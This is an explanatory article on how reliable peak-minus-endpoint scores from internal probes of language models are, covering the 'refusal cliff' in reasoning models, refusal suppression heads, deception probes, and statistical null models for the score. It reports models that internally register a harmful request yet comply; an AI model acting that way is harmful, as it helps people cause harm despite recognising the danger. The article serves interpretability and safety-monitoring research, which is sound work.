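# How reliable are peak-minus-endpoint scores built from a model's internal signals?

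## What the score is and what it is used to claim

A peak-minus-endpoint score is the highest value in a series of measurements taken inside a language model, minus the last value. Researchers use it to look for signals that were strong while the model processed a request but weak by the time it answered. Refusal is the usual example. A model may show internal signals that predict a refusal while it processes a request for help with a crime, and then comply.

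### Activations, probes and trajectories

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's list, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. These lists are called the model's activations, or hidden states. In a model with seven or eight billion parameters, each list holds a few thousand numbers. A model with 32 layers produces 32,000 lists when it reads 1,000 tokens.

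A person cannot usually tell what a single number in a list stands for, so researchers train a probe. A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A logistic function then squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

P = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b the constant and σ the logistic function. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2.2 gives about 0.9, and a sum of −2.9 gives about 0.05. Researchers find the weights by collecting activations from two labelled sets of examples, such as refusals and ordinary answers, and fitting the probe to tell them apart. This does not change the language model. The probe learns whatever best separates the two sets, which may not be the property the labels describe.

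A single probe reading comes from one layer at one token position. Applying the probe at successive token positions in the same layer produces a series of readings, which *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls a probe trajectory. A researcher can also keep the token fixed and take readings at successively higher layers.

The same text can yield different trajectories, depending on what goes into each reading. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied a probe to one token at a time in seven reasoning models, neighbouring readings differed by 0.26 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They therefore gave the probe a running maximum of the model's internal features over all tokens so far, which made the series much steadier. The same formula thus measures a different kind of fall in each series.

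### The score and its relatives

Write x(t) for the reading at step t and T for the last step. The peak-to-end score is

D = max x(t) − x(T)

where the maximum runs over all steps, including the last. Suppose a refusal probe gives six readings over a short piece of reasoning: 0.30, 0.70, 0.90, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60. The highest is 0.90 and the last is 0.60, so D is 0.30.

Three other summaries of the same series are easy to confuse with D. The plateau-to-end score replaces the maximum with the mean over a stretch fixed in advance. The maximum drawdown, which comes from finance, is the largest fall from any reading to a later one. The last-to-max ratio divides the last reading by the highest. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compute D, the maximum drawdown and the last-to-max ratio, along with several dozen other features of a trajectory.

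| Summary | Calculation on the six readings | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Peak-to-end score, D | 0.90 − 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Plateau-to-end score, plateau fixed as readings 2 to 5 | 0.725 − 0.60 | 0.125 |
| Maximum drawdown | 0.90 − 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Last-to-max ratio | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.67 |

A mean cannot exceed the maximum, so the plateau-to-end score is never larger than D. D is never larger than the maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from any reading to a later one and so is at least as large as the fall from the peak to the last reading. In this example the drawdown is larger than D because the signal fell to 0.50 and then partly recovered. The ratio does not depend on the signal's scale, so a signal that falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and one that falls from 0.10 to 0.05 both have a ratio of 0.5, though their D scores are 0.45 and 0.05.

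D cannot be negative. If the signal rises to the very end, the last reading is the maximum and D is 0. The plateau-to-end score, by contrast, is negative when the signal ends above its plateau. D also ignores the order of all readings before the last, so shuffling the first five readings above would still give 0.30. A single early spike and a long, steady plateau with the same height and the same final reading get the same score, although only the plateau fits the usual picture of a signal that persisted and was then suppressed.

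### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models write a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer and end it with a short fixed sequence of tokens, the thinking-end template. Some of these models comply with harmful requests at high rates. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) uses a refusal probe to test whether such models fail to detect the harm or detect it and comply anyway.

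Their probe was a logistic classifier of the kind described above. For refusals, they used responses to AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, if a phrase like "I'm sorry" appeared in the first 32 tokens. For compliance, they used harmless prompts and their answers from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. They ran each example through the model under study, including its reasoning and the closing template, and kept the last layer's activations at the final token. With 256 training examples, the probe was over 95% accurate on held-out data, and it also did well on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests.

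They then applied this probe at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and rescaled positions to a 0–100 scale so that traces of different lengths could be compared. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score climbed gradually, levelled off, and dropped sharply over the last few tokens, around the closing template. Yin and colleagues called this drop the refusal cliff. The plateau before it was about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did well on the safety benchmarks, showed little or no cliff, and in such models the score sometimes rose at the end. The cliff was larger in deeper layers.

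Yin and colleagues measure the cliff in each example with what they call the misalignment score, which they use to select training data. They define it in two ways. In the introduction, it is the absolute difference between the mean of the plateau and the final reading. In Section 5, which describes the selection method, it is the maximum refusal score during the reasoning minus the final one, and they call that maximum "the plateau".

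The two definitions nearly agree on a long, smooth plateau, but on the six readings above they give 0.125 and 0.30. They also differ when the signal rises. If the plateau is at 0.40 and the last reading is 0.70, the absolute difference is 0.30, the same as for a fall from 0.70 to 0.40, while the version with the maximum gives 0. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose a definition, and the choice can change which examples score highest.

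Yin and colleagues trained and validated the probe on final tokens, so its accuracy of over 95% applies to the last reading, x(T). The peak comes from the middle of the reasoning, which the validation data did not cover, so its value is an extrapolation, though it may be a good one.

A probe could also separate the training sets by detecting harm instead of refusal, because the refusals came from harmful requests and the compliant answers from harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the two properties differently. Pushing activations along a harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. A high plateau in the refusal score might therefore show only that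 the activations encode the harm of the request, not that a refusal is under way.

### Evidence that the fall is real

Yin and colleagues argue that the closing template doesn't explain the cliff, because benign prompts end with the same template and show no cliff. The concern is that the template's tokens are unlike ordinary reasoning, so a probe could give low readings on them for reasons unrelated to refusal.

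This helps less than it seems to, because a benign prompt starts with a low refusal score, which can't fall far. Suppose the template lowered the probe's weighted sum by 3 on every prompt, harmful or not. A score of 0.90 would fall to about 0.31, while a score of 0.05 would fall to almost 0. Only the first drop would be easy to see on a plot, even though the template lowered both weighted sums equally. Comparing the weighted sums before the logistic function is applied would be a fairer test.

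Yin and colleagues found stronger evidence by clipping the model's reasoning, inserting the closing marker early and forcing the model to answer. The cliff shrank, and the model refused more often. The closing marker was still there, so it cannot account for the full drop by itself, and something in the longer reasoning also contributes.

Yin and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model responsible for the cliff. An attention head is a component within a layer that moves information from earlier positions to the current one. At the position of the cliff, they passed each head's output separately through the probe, without the logistic function, and recorded whether it raised or lowered the refusal score. They found that a small fraction of heads, scattered across the deeper layers, lowered it strongly, and they call these refusal suppression heads.

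They then ablated the heads, multiplying their output by zero, and used cut-offs of 1%, 3% and 10% to decide which heads to include. At the 10% cut-off, the refusal score at the last token more than doubled. At 3%, the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that led to harmful output, fell below 10%. Before any repair, the distilled models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which had learned from the reasoning traces of a stronger model, had attack success rates of 31.2% and 32.0% on JailbreakBench.

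The change in behaviour is better evidence than the rise in the probe's reading. Yin and colleagues chose the heads because their output lowered that reading, so removing them was almost guaranteed to raise it. The probe plays no part in judging the answers, so the change in behaviour links at least some of the low final reading to components that affect whether the model complies. But removing heads can damage a model, and a model that writes broken text also gives fewer harmful answers. Yin and colleagues left the 10% cut-off out of their generation tests because removing many heads may make the output collapse. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen heads would show how much of the improvement is specific to the suppression heads.

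Researchers also disagree about what the fall means. Yin and colleagues read it as the model changing late from rejecting the request to complying with it. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little sign of late changes in four open reasoning models. They cut each reasoning trace at several points, sampled eight final responses from each cut, and measured how much the responses disagreed about whether to refuse. Their scale runs from 0, when all eight responses agree, to 1, when they split evenly, and fair coin flips would average 0.875. Disagreement was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning and kept falling.

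Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the activations of eventual refusals and eventual compliances are at each position. The two groups were well separated at the first token of the reasoning, poorly separated through the middle, and well separated again at the end. If the poorly aligned models behave the same way, the outcome was mostly settled long before the cliff, and the activations are a poor guide to it during the plateau. The drop at the end would then be a real fall in the probe's reading, but it would come from the probe starting to reflect a decision already made, rather than from a change in the decision.

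The four models limit the comparison because they include Phi-4-Reasoning and a Qwen3 model, and Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in those families. Ri and colleagues present their result as complementary to the refusal cliff.

### The same score across layers

Other researchers compute the drop over layers to test whether an answer is easy to read from the middle layers but harder from the last. Most of this work uses a separate probe for each layer and takes the probe's accuracy over a whole set of examples as the reading. This gives one drop per model and task, whereas the refusal cliff gives one per example.

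Letter counting is a clear example. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, 2026) asked small models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The models' accuracy was close to chance, yet linear probes recovered the right count with over 80% accuracy from most layers. The last layers shifted probability away from the correct answer towards a default such as "1".

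Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, report what they call a peak-to-final-layer drop for 25 models that graded English essays. They compared each model's best layer, out of 16 to 42, with its last layer, using R², the share of the variation in human grades that a probe can predict. The median drop was 34% of the peak.

The drop does not occur in every model. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) evaluates a probe for unanswerable questions by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In Qwen-7B, the AUC was 0.963 in layers 17–19 and fell to 0.845 at the last layer, but in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B it stayed close to its peak.

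The endpoint can be measured before or after the final rescaling that models apply to their activations before producing output, and this choice changes the score. For one model in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe for correct answers peaked at an AUC of 0.800 and ended at 0.684 before the rescaling or 0.698 after it, a drop of 0.116 or 0.102.

A signal may also fall towards the last layer without the model specifically suppressing it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) attributes such a decline to the final layers, which may discard general information about the text in order to predict the next token.

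Sometimes the fall is what the user asked for. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told a model not to use a certain word and tracked the word's probability by applying the model's output step to each layer. The probability peaked around layer 25 of 28 and then fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when it disobeyed, so a large D in that experiment marks a success.

### What researchers conclude from the score

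Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion from these numbers. The first is about a single example, such as that the refusal signal was high and then fell on one prompt. Supporting that conclusion requires knowing how large D would have been if the signal had only fluctuated, because D is never negative and a fluctuating series usually ends below its highest reading.

Researchers may also use the score to claim that some examples dropped more than others. Yin and colleagues rely on this claim when they select the examples with the largest scores for training. The absolute size of D matters less here, because the ranking would stay the same if fluctuation added 0.20 to every score. The claim depends on whether the real drops differ by more than the error in each score. If every example in a set dropped by the same real amount, ranking by D would sort them by noise, even though each one did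 drop.

The third conclusion compares models, for instance that a distilled model has a cliff and Qwen3-Thinking has none. Each model has its own activations and therefore its own probe, and the models' reasoning traces may differ in length. A probe that gives more extreme probabilities will produce larger drops from the same underlying change, and a longer trace has more chances for a high reading. A difference in average D between two models can therefore come from the probes, the trace lengths, or a real difference in how far the signal falls.

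## Deciding what counts as noise in a trajectory

Whether a refusal signal dropped on one prompt, and whether it dropped further there than on another prompt, both depend on how much error the probe's readings contain. Psychologists faced the same problem with test scores, and their usual starting point is the classical model:

observed reading = true score + error

An example's true score is the average reading it would get over many repetitions of the measurement, not a quantity hidden inside the language model. The error is the difference between one reading and that average. Reliability is the share of the variance between examples' readings that comes from differences in their true scores. It is 1 if every difference between examples would reappear on repetition and 0 if none would.

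Measurement error has no definite meaning until the researcher says what counts as a repetition. Suppose a refusal probe gives 0.90 at the last token of a reasoning trace. Running the same text through the same model and probe gives 0.90 again, so the error is zero. But if the model wrote many new traces for the same prompt, the final readings might average 0.60, and the error in the original reading would be 0.30.

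Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, give a rule for when to average over a setting. If the description of the reported result includes the setting, as "last-layer refusal score" includes the layer, the setting is part of the question and each of its values needs its own analysis. If the description omits the setting and any value could stand in for any other, as with a random seed, the researcher should average over it. Li and Ni make this choice before looking at the data, and in doubtful cases they analyse the values separately, because averaging can hide a real difference. On one set of science questions, for example, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no solved examples in the prompt but trailed by 16.6 with two. Averaging the two results shows only a 6.4-point lead for Qwen.

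### Rerunning the same text

The same text can give slightly different readings. Graphics processors add long lists of rounded numbers, and the order of addition can depend on the batch size, which is the number of texts processed together. Changing the order can slightly change the sum.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how much this matters for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three levels of numerical precision. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise either positive film reviews or spam messages. Each probe read one of four layers at one of four positions: the last token of the prompt, or the 5th, 10th or 20th token the model generated. For the last layer, Khatri also applied the same probe to two runs over the same examples and counted how often its classification changed.

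At the prompt, where both runs had identical text, 0.076% of verdicts changed. At the generated tokens, 0.12–0.15% changed in examples where the two runs had produced matching tokens. Where the tokens had diverged, the rate was 3.75% at token 5 and 12.9% at token 20. The models always chose their most probable next token, so the texts diverged only because rounding changed which of two almost equally probable tokens ranked first. In bfloat16, a lower-precision number format, changing the batch size alone made a quarter of the examples diverge by token 20.

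Rounding therefore adds negligible error when the text is fixed, but changes in the text add a lot. The flip rates may understate how much the readings moved, since a reading can fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing a yes-or-no verdict. The probabilities from the two runs correlated at 1.000 at the prompt and 0.961 at token 20, but the second figure includes the many examples whose text had not changed. Detecting a suppressed refusal is also harder than Khatri's tasks, so its readings may be closer to the decision boundary and flip more often.

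### New traces, new probes and new wordings

Reasoning models usually sample their tokens at random, so a second trace for the same prompt soon differs from the first. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that a single trace is not enough to interpret such a model, and that researchers should study the distribution of traces a prompt can produce. Whether the variation between traces counts as error depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know which prompts tend to produce a refusal cliff should treat it as error, but it is part of the true score when the question is why one particular trace ended in a harmful answer.

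A new trace also differs in length and wording, so its 300th reading has no counterpart in the old one. Researchers can compare the two traces' last readings or D scores, but not their trajectories step by step.

Retraining a probe with only a new random seed often barely changes its performance. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), the AUC of a probe for one model had a standard deviation of 0.002 across three seeds. Performance can vary more when the probe performs poorly. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 from three seeds for one version of Gemma-4.

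Changing the contrast that defines the training labels can matter far more. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes for deception in Gemma 2 9B. The training data paired the same factual statements with an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive, and the team varied the wording of both instructions. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. Some pairs targeted particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, so part of this variance reflects probes for different things, and a researcher who swaps one pair for another may be changing what the probe measures.

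All these figures describe a probe's performance over a whole dataset, which can stay steady while individual readings change. In Khatri's experiment, 2.76% of verdicts changed between runs, but accuracy at token 20 moved by only 0.31 percentage points because the verdicts that became wrong were nearly offset by those that became right. A stable AUC across seeds is therefore weak evidence that each example's D is stable.

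Rewording the prompt can alter the activations. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, rearranged their word order or translated them. As the text became less like ordinary training text, probes separated true statements from false ones less well. They trained and tested the probes on the altered statements, so the decline was not just a failure of old probes on new text. Li and Ni found that benchmark scores also depend on the prompt. When they estimated how hard each question was for a model using a single wording of the instructions and a single order of the answer options, the estimate's reliability was at most 0.65 for every model.

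### Reactions to single tokens

A probe may also give a high reading at a word for reasons that have little to do with the property it was meant to detect. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that weighted specialised vocabulary so heavily that they wrongly classified talk of game strategy as harmful intent.

This is a particular risk for probes like the one Yin and colleagues trained on final tokens and then applied at every position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that activations at intermediate tokens have their own averages and spread. In its experiments, applying a probe fitted at the last token to every token and keeping the highest reading separated the examples less well than using the last-token reading alone.

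Such reactions recur every time the same text goes through the model. The six readings in the earlier example were 0.30, 0.70, 0.90, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.63. If the model's disposition to refuse stayed at 0.63 throughout, and the probe's response to individual words caused all the variation, a hundred reruns would return the same six readings and a D of 0.30 each time. Test-retest reliability would look perfect, but all of D would be error because the disposition did not change during the example.

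Maximum bias is the tendency of the highest of several noisy readings to exceed the highest true value. Averaging over reruns does not reduce it, because the maximum falls on the same word every time, the one that raises the probe's reading most. To expose the error, the researcher has to change the words or use a probe that reacts to different ones.

### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory extends the classical model to several sources of error at once. The researcher varies each source and estimates how much of the variance in scores it produces.

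Suppose a researcher takes 100 prompts, has the model write five traces for each, and applies four refusal probes, each trained on a different sample of the same kind of data. The model has to generate only 500 traces, because all four probes can use the same stored activations. Taking the last reading as the score gives 100 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 scores, and D could take its place. Each score is a sum:

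score = overall mean + prompt + trace + probe + (prompt × probe) + residual

Every term after the mean has its own variance, called a variance component. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Component | What produces it | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Some prompts give higher scores than others | 0.010 |
| Trace | The score changes when the model writes a new trace | 0.010 |
| Probe | One probe reads higher than another on everything | 0.002 |
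| Prompt × probe | The probes rank the prompts differently | 0.004 |
| Residual | Probes disagree about particular traces, plus any other error | 0.002 |

To estimate the components, the researcher computes a mean square (MS) for each term, which is its sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. A mean square also contains variance from other terms, which has to come out. For this design:

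trace = (MS of traces − MS of residual) / 4

prompt × probe = (MS of prompt × probe − MS of residual) / 5

prompt = (MS of prompts − MS of traces − MS of prompt × probe + MS of residual) / 20

Each divisor is the number of scores behind an effect: four per trace (one from each probe), five per combination of prompt and probe (one from each trace), and 20 per prompt. An estimate can be negative by chance, in which case researchers usually set it to zero. Software for mixed-effects models can also make these estimates, even when some scores are missing.

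Reliability calculated from the same components depends on the conditions across which the ranking of examples should hold. The probe component is left out here because it raises or lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking.

| The ranking should hold over | True variance | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns of the same trace with the same probe | 0.026 | about 0 | about 1 |
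| New probes on the same traces | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.77 |
| New traces with the same probe | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.54 |
| New traces and new probes | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.38 |

If the researcher needs the score's size as well as its rank, for instance to apply a fixed cut-off, the probe component also counts as error, and the last figure falls to 0.36.

The components also show where more data would help. Averaging over five traces raises the reliability over new traces and probes from 0.38 to 0.61, because it divides the trace variance by five, though it doesn't change the prompt × probe variance. Averaging four probes on one trace raises it only to 0.47, and doing both raises it to 0.76.

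*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a similar case with simulated data. In the simulation, three language models rate 120 written requests for politeness and appropriateness, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination of model and wording. Agreement between runs was 0.93, but the reliability of a single rating was 0.74 once differences between wordings and models counted as error. Five runs of one combination raised reliability only to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two wordings and two models raised it to 0.88.

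Kishore's example also shows that the method estimates variance imprecisely when there are few models or probes. With only three models, the 95% interval for the variance between models ran from 0.020 to 4.136, around an estimate of 0.077. Four probes would leave the probe component almost as uncertain. The prompt × probe component, which affects rankings, would be estimated much more precisely because it draws on all 100 prompts.

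The other weakness is that the analysis counts a shared bias as true variance. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into all the simulated model ratings, and the reliability figures did not reveal it. If all four refusal probes reacted to the word "weapon", prompts that led the model to use that word would score higher with every probe and in most traces. This would increase the prompt component and make the score look more reliable.

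### The intraclass correlation

When only one source varies, the usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It compares how much examples differ from one another with how much repeated scores of the same example differ. For K repetitions of each example,

ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (K − 1) × MSW)

where MSB is the mean square between examples and MSW the mean square within them. In the design above, with five traces per prompt and a single probe, the expected values are 0.082 for MSB and 0.012 for MSW. The ICC is then 0.070 / 0.130, or 0.54, matching the table's figure for new traces with the same probe. This is the reliability of one trace's score. The reliability of the five-trace mean is 1 − MSW/MSB, or 0.85.

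An estimated ICC can fall below zero when the average scores of different examples differ less than the variation among repeated scores would produce by chance. The share of variance it estimates cannot be negative, so a negative estimate is best read as showing no reliable differences between examples.

This formula is the one-way form, which suits traces because the first trace for one prompt is unrelated to the first trace for another. But the same probe is used for every prompt, so it can shift all their scores together. The two-way form estimates that shift separately, so the researcher can decide whether to count it as error.

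An ICC also depends on how much the examples differ from one another. If the 100 prompts were near-copies and the prompt variance were 0.002 instead of 0.010, the reliability over new traces and probes would drop from 0.38 to 0.11, even though the readings were no noisier. A reliability figure from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts therefore doesn't apply to a set of harmful prompts alone.

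### One score with several reliabilities

Research on automated interpretability shows how much these figures can differ in real data. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable pattern in text. A language model writes an explanation of a feature from texts that activate it, and another model scores the feature by testing that explanation.

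van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of this process at a time: the collection of texts (four), the random draw of example texts (five), the model that wrote the explanation (two) and the wording of the explanation (three paraphrases). These are their ICCs for two kinds of score on features of the small model Pythia-160M. The simulation score measures how well the explanation predicts the feature's activation, and the detection score how well it separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

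| Source varied | Simulation score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.860 | 0.824 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.568 | 0.747 |
| Collection of texts | 0.028 | 0.151 |
| Random draw of example texts | −0.021 | 0.178 |

A researcher who had tested only paraphrases would have called both scores reliable. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that even the paraphrase result may overstate the scores' reliability, because the same model wrote the paraphrases and did the scoring.

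The near-zero figure for simulation under random draws may partly reflect a shift in most features' scores from draw to draw. The average simulation score over all features ranged from −0.124 to 0.522 across the five draws, which is far too much for chance with more than 200 features. The one-way ICC that van der Ben and colleagues used for draws counts such a shift as error. This cannot explain the low figure for detection, because average detection scores stayed between 0.611 and 0.629.

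The low ICCs across collections of texts may also partly reflect real differences rather than error. A feature that responds to programming code may deserve a different score on Wikipedia than on GitHub, and a researcher who reports scores for each collection separately would treat that difference as a finding. But van der Ben and colleagues also compared two collections of general web text, the Pile and C4, where specialisation is a poor explanation for disagreement. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one collection overlapped with the top ten on the other less than would be expected by chance.

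## How large the score is when nothing has dropped

After deciding which variation counts as error, a researcher uses a null model to estimate how large D would be if that error were the only source of variation. The null model describes the readings of a signal that never dropped. Its average D is well above zero, and the researcher compares the observed score with that average.

### Why noise gives a positive score

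D is never negative because the maximum includes the last reading, and it is 0 only when the last reading is the highest. Any noise therefore makes the average D positive, unless it always puts the highest reading at the end.

Suppose the true signal is flat at a level μ and each of T readings adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The last reading averages μ. The highest averages μ + m(T)·σ, where m(T) is the average maximum of T draws from a standard normal distribution. The level cancels, which leaves

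average D = m(T)·σ

With two readings this is easy to check. They differ by 1.128σ on average, and the last is the lower one half the time, so D averages 0.564σ. For longer series,

m(T) = T ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(T−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the normal density at x, and Φ(x)^(T−1) is the chance that the other T − 1 readings all fall below x. The factor T is there because any of the readings could be the highest.

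Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, evaluates this integral for the range, the highest value minus the lowest. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the average maximum is half the average range. Cook's average ranges of 3.078 for ten readings and 5.015 for a hundred therefore give average maximums of 1.54σ and 2.51σ. For T = 1,000 readings, the approximation (0.2069 ln ln T + 0.942)⁴, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives 3.24σ.

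The table shows the average D for a flat signal, in units of σ. The last two columns are for errors with the same standard deviation as the normal errors but a different shape. Uniform errors are equally likely anywhere in a limited range, and exponential errors have a long upper tail.

| Readings, T | Normal errors | √(2 ln T) | Uniform errors | Exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.42 | 1.93 |
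| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 1.70 | 4.19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 1.73 | 6.49 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 1.73 | 8.79 |

With normal errors, the average score grows slowly with the number of readings, T. Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, explain the rate by taking the typical maximum to be the height that about one reading in T exceeds. The chance that a normal error exceeds a height h shrinks roughly as exp(−h²/2σ²). Setting this equal to 1/T and solving for h gives σ√(2 ln T). Going from 100 readings to 10,000 doubles ln T, so the typical maximum rises by a factor of about 1.41.

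The formula σ√(2 ln T) describes how the score grows with the number of readings, T, better than it estimates the score's size. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions for the Mean*, recommend against using it as an approximation unless the sample is "fantastically large". For 500 readings with σ = 1, it gives 3.53, while the true value is 3.04. They recommend the normal quantile Φ⁻¹(1 − e^(−γ)/T) instead, which gives 3.06 (γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577). A researcher who subtracted σ√(2 ln T) from observed scores to correct for noise would subtract too much and could miss a real drop.

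At the lengths of most reasoning traces, the shape of the error distribution affects the score more than these refinements do. With a hundred readings, exponential errors produce an average D about two and a half times as large as uniform errors with the same σ. If a probe occasionally spikes on a single word, its errors have a long upper tail, so the normal column would understate its null score.

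D also varies from one flat series to the next. With normal errors, its standard deviation is about 1.1σ, whether T is 10 or 1,000. Most of that variation comes from the last reading, because the maximum of many readings is fairly stable. At T = 100, the maximum has a standard deviation of only 0.43σ. Two flat signals with the same noise level can therefore easily differ in D by more than σ, usually because the one with the larger D happened to have a low last reading.

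For a flat signal of a hundred readings, 2.51σ is also the average amount by which the highest observed value exceeds the highest true value, μ. This bias is smaller when the true signal has a distinct peak. If one true value stands 6σ above all the others, the highest reading will nearly always come from that position, and its error averages close to zero. A long plateau is close to the worst case, because noise can make any of its many readings the highest. No single correction therefore suits every trajectory, since subtracting 2.51σ would be about right for a plateau but far too much for a sharp peak.

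### When the signal wanders

Independent errors leave the signal at μ throughout. A signal could instead drift by chance, each reading starting from the previous one:

x(t) = x(t−1) + step

If the signal's steps are independent and equally likely to go up or down by a given amount, the signal is a random walk. It has no tendency to fall, but D becomes much larger.

We can find the distribution of D by reading the walk backwards from its last reading and measuring every height relative to that reading. For example, the walk 0, 1, 3, 2, 1 has a D of 3 − 1 = 2. Read backwards and measured from the final 1, it becomes 0, 1, 2, 0, −1, whose maximum is also 2. The reversal changes the order of the steps and flips their signs, but upward and downward steps are equally likely, so the reversed series is a random walk of the same kind. D therefore has the same distribution as the maximum height a random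 walk reaches above its starting point.

*The Brownian Drawdown Process* (2023) gives this argument for Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and combines it with the reflection principle. Once a path reaches a height h above its start, it is equally likely to end above or below h, so the chance of reaching h is twice the chance of ending above it. This equals the chance of ending more than h from the start in either direction. The maximum therefore has the same distribution as the distance between the start and the end, and so does D.

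After T steps with standard deviation s, that distance averages s√(2T/π), which is 8.0s for T = 100. *Results on the Supremum of Fractional Brownian Motion* (2009) credits Lévy with the result that the equivalence holds for the whole history of D as well as its final value.

Probe readings come at separate tokens, and a continuous path can peak between two of them, so 8.0 is slightly too high. Comtet and Majumdar, in *Precise Asymptotics for a Random Walker's Maximum*, show that the correction approaches a constant as the walk gets longer. For normal steps it is −0.583s, which gives 7.4s. The exact average for any T follows from Spitzer's identity, a general result about the maxima of random walks. In the form used by *Convex hulls of planar random walks* (2017), the average maximum is a sum over k from 1 to T of the average positive part of the walk's position after k steps, divided by k.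 For normal steps this becomes

average D = (s/√(2π)) × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T)

and for T = 100 the result is 7.42s.

D can also be updated as each reading arrives. The new D is the old D minus the change in the signal, or 0 if the result is negative. The waiting times of successive customers in a queue follow the same rule, and *Spitzer's identity for discrete random walks* (2017) treats both as a reflected random walk, which cannot go below zero.

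The scores from a random walk are also far more spread out than those from independent noise. In the continuous approximation, values of D near 0 are the most common, but one walk in twenty gives a D above 19.6s after 100 steps. Pruszczyk and Schehr's notes give a formula for the chance that D is exactly 0, which holds for any continuous, symmetric distribution of steps. After 100 steps the chance is 5.6%, compared with only 1% for the last of 101 readings to be the highest when the errors are independent.

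The maximum drawdown needs an even higher baseline than D. For a walk with no trend, it averages about 1.25s√T in the continuous approximation, or 12.5s over 100 steps, compared with 8.0s for D. *On the Maximum Drawdown of a Brownian Motion* (2004) finds that the average maximum drawdown grows in proportion to T when the signal tends to fall, to √T when it has no trend, and only to the logarithm of T when it tends to rise.

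Refusal scores often climb during the reasoning, so the rising case matters here. If a walk rises by an average of 0.2s per step, its average D levels off near 2.5s as the trace gets longer, because the signal keeps passing its earlier peaks. But the maximum drawdown keeps growing, because a longer trace has more chances for a large fall. A formula in *Limiting Distribution of Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Drift* gives an average maximum drawdown of about 12.4s after 1,000 steps and 18.2s after 10,000.

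### Signals between the two

A real trajectory probably lies between independent noise and a random walk. Neighbouring readings resemble each other because they come from nearly the same text, but the signal doesn't wander off indefinitely. A simple model of this keeps a fraction of the last deviation from μ and adds a new random step:

x(t) − μ = a·(x(t−1) − μ) + step

When a = 0 the errors are independent, and when a = 1 the signal is a random walk. For values in between, two readings are less correlated the further apart they are.

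Pruszczyk and Schehr divide a correlated series of length T into blocks of length ξ, about as long as the correlation lasts. The highest readings of different blocks are then nearly independent, so the maximum of the series behaves like the maximum of T/ξ independent values. Over long traces, the average D still grows only like the square root of the logarithm of T, as it does for independent errors.

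*Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives σ√(2 ln T) as an upper bound on the average maximum of T normal errors, whether or not they are independent. So even if the correlations are unknown, a flat signal with normal errors has an average D of at most 3.03σ over 100 readings. The bound doesn't apply to a random walk, because its spread keeps growing with each step.

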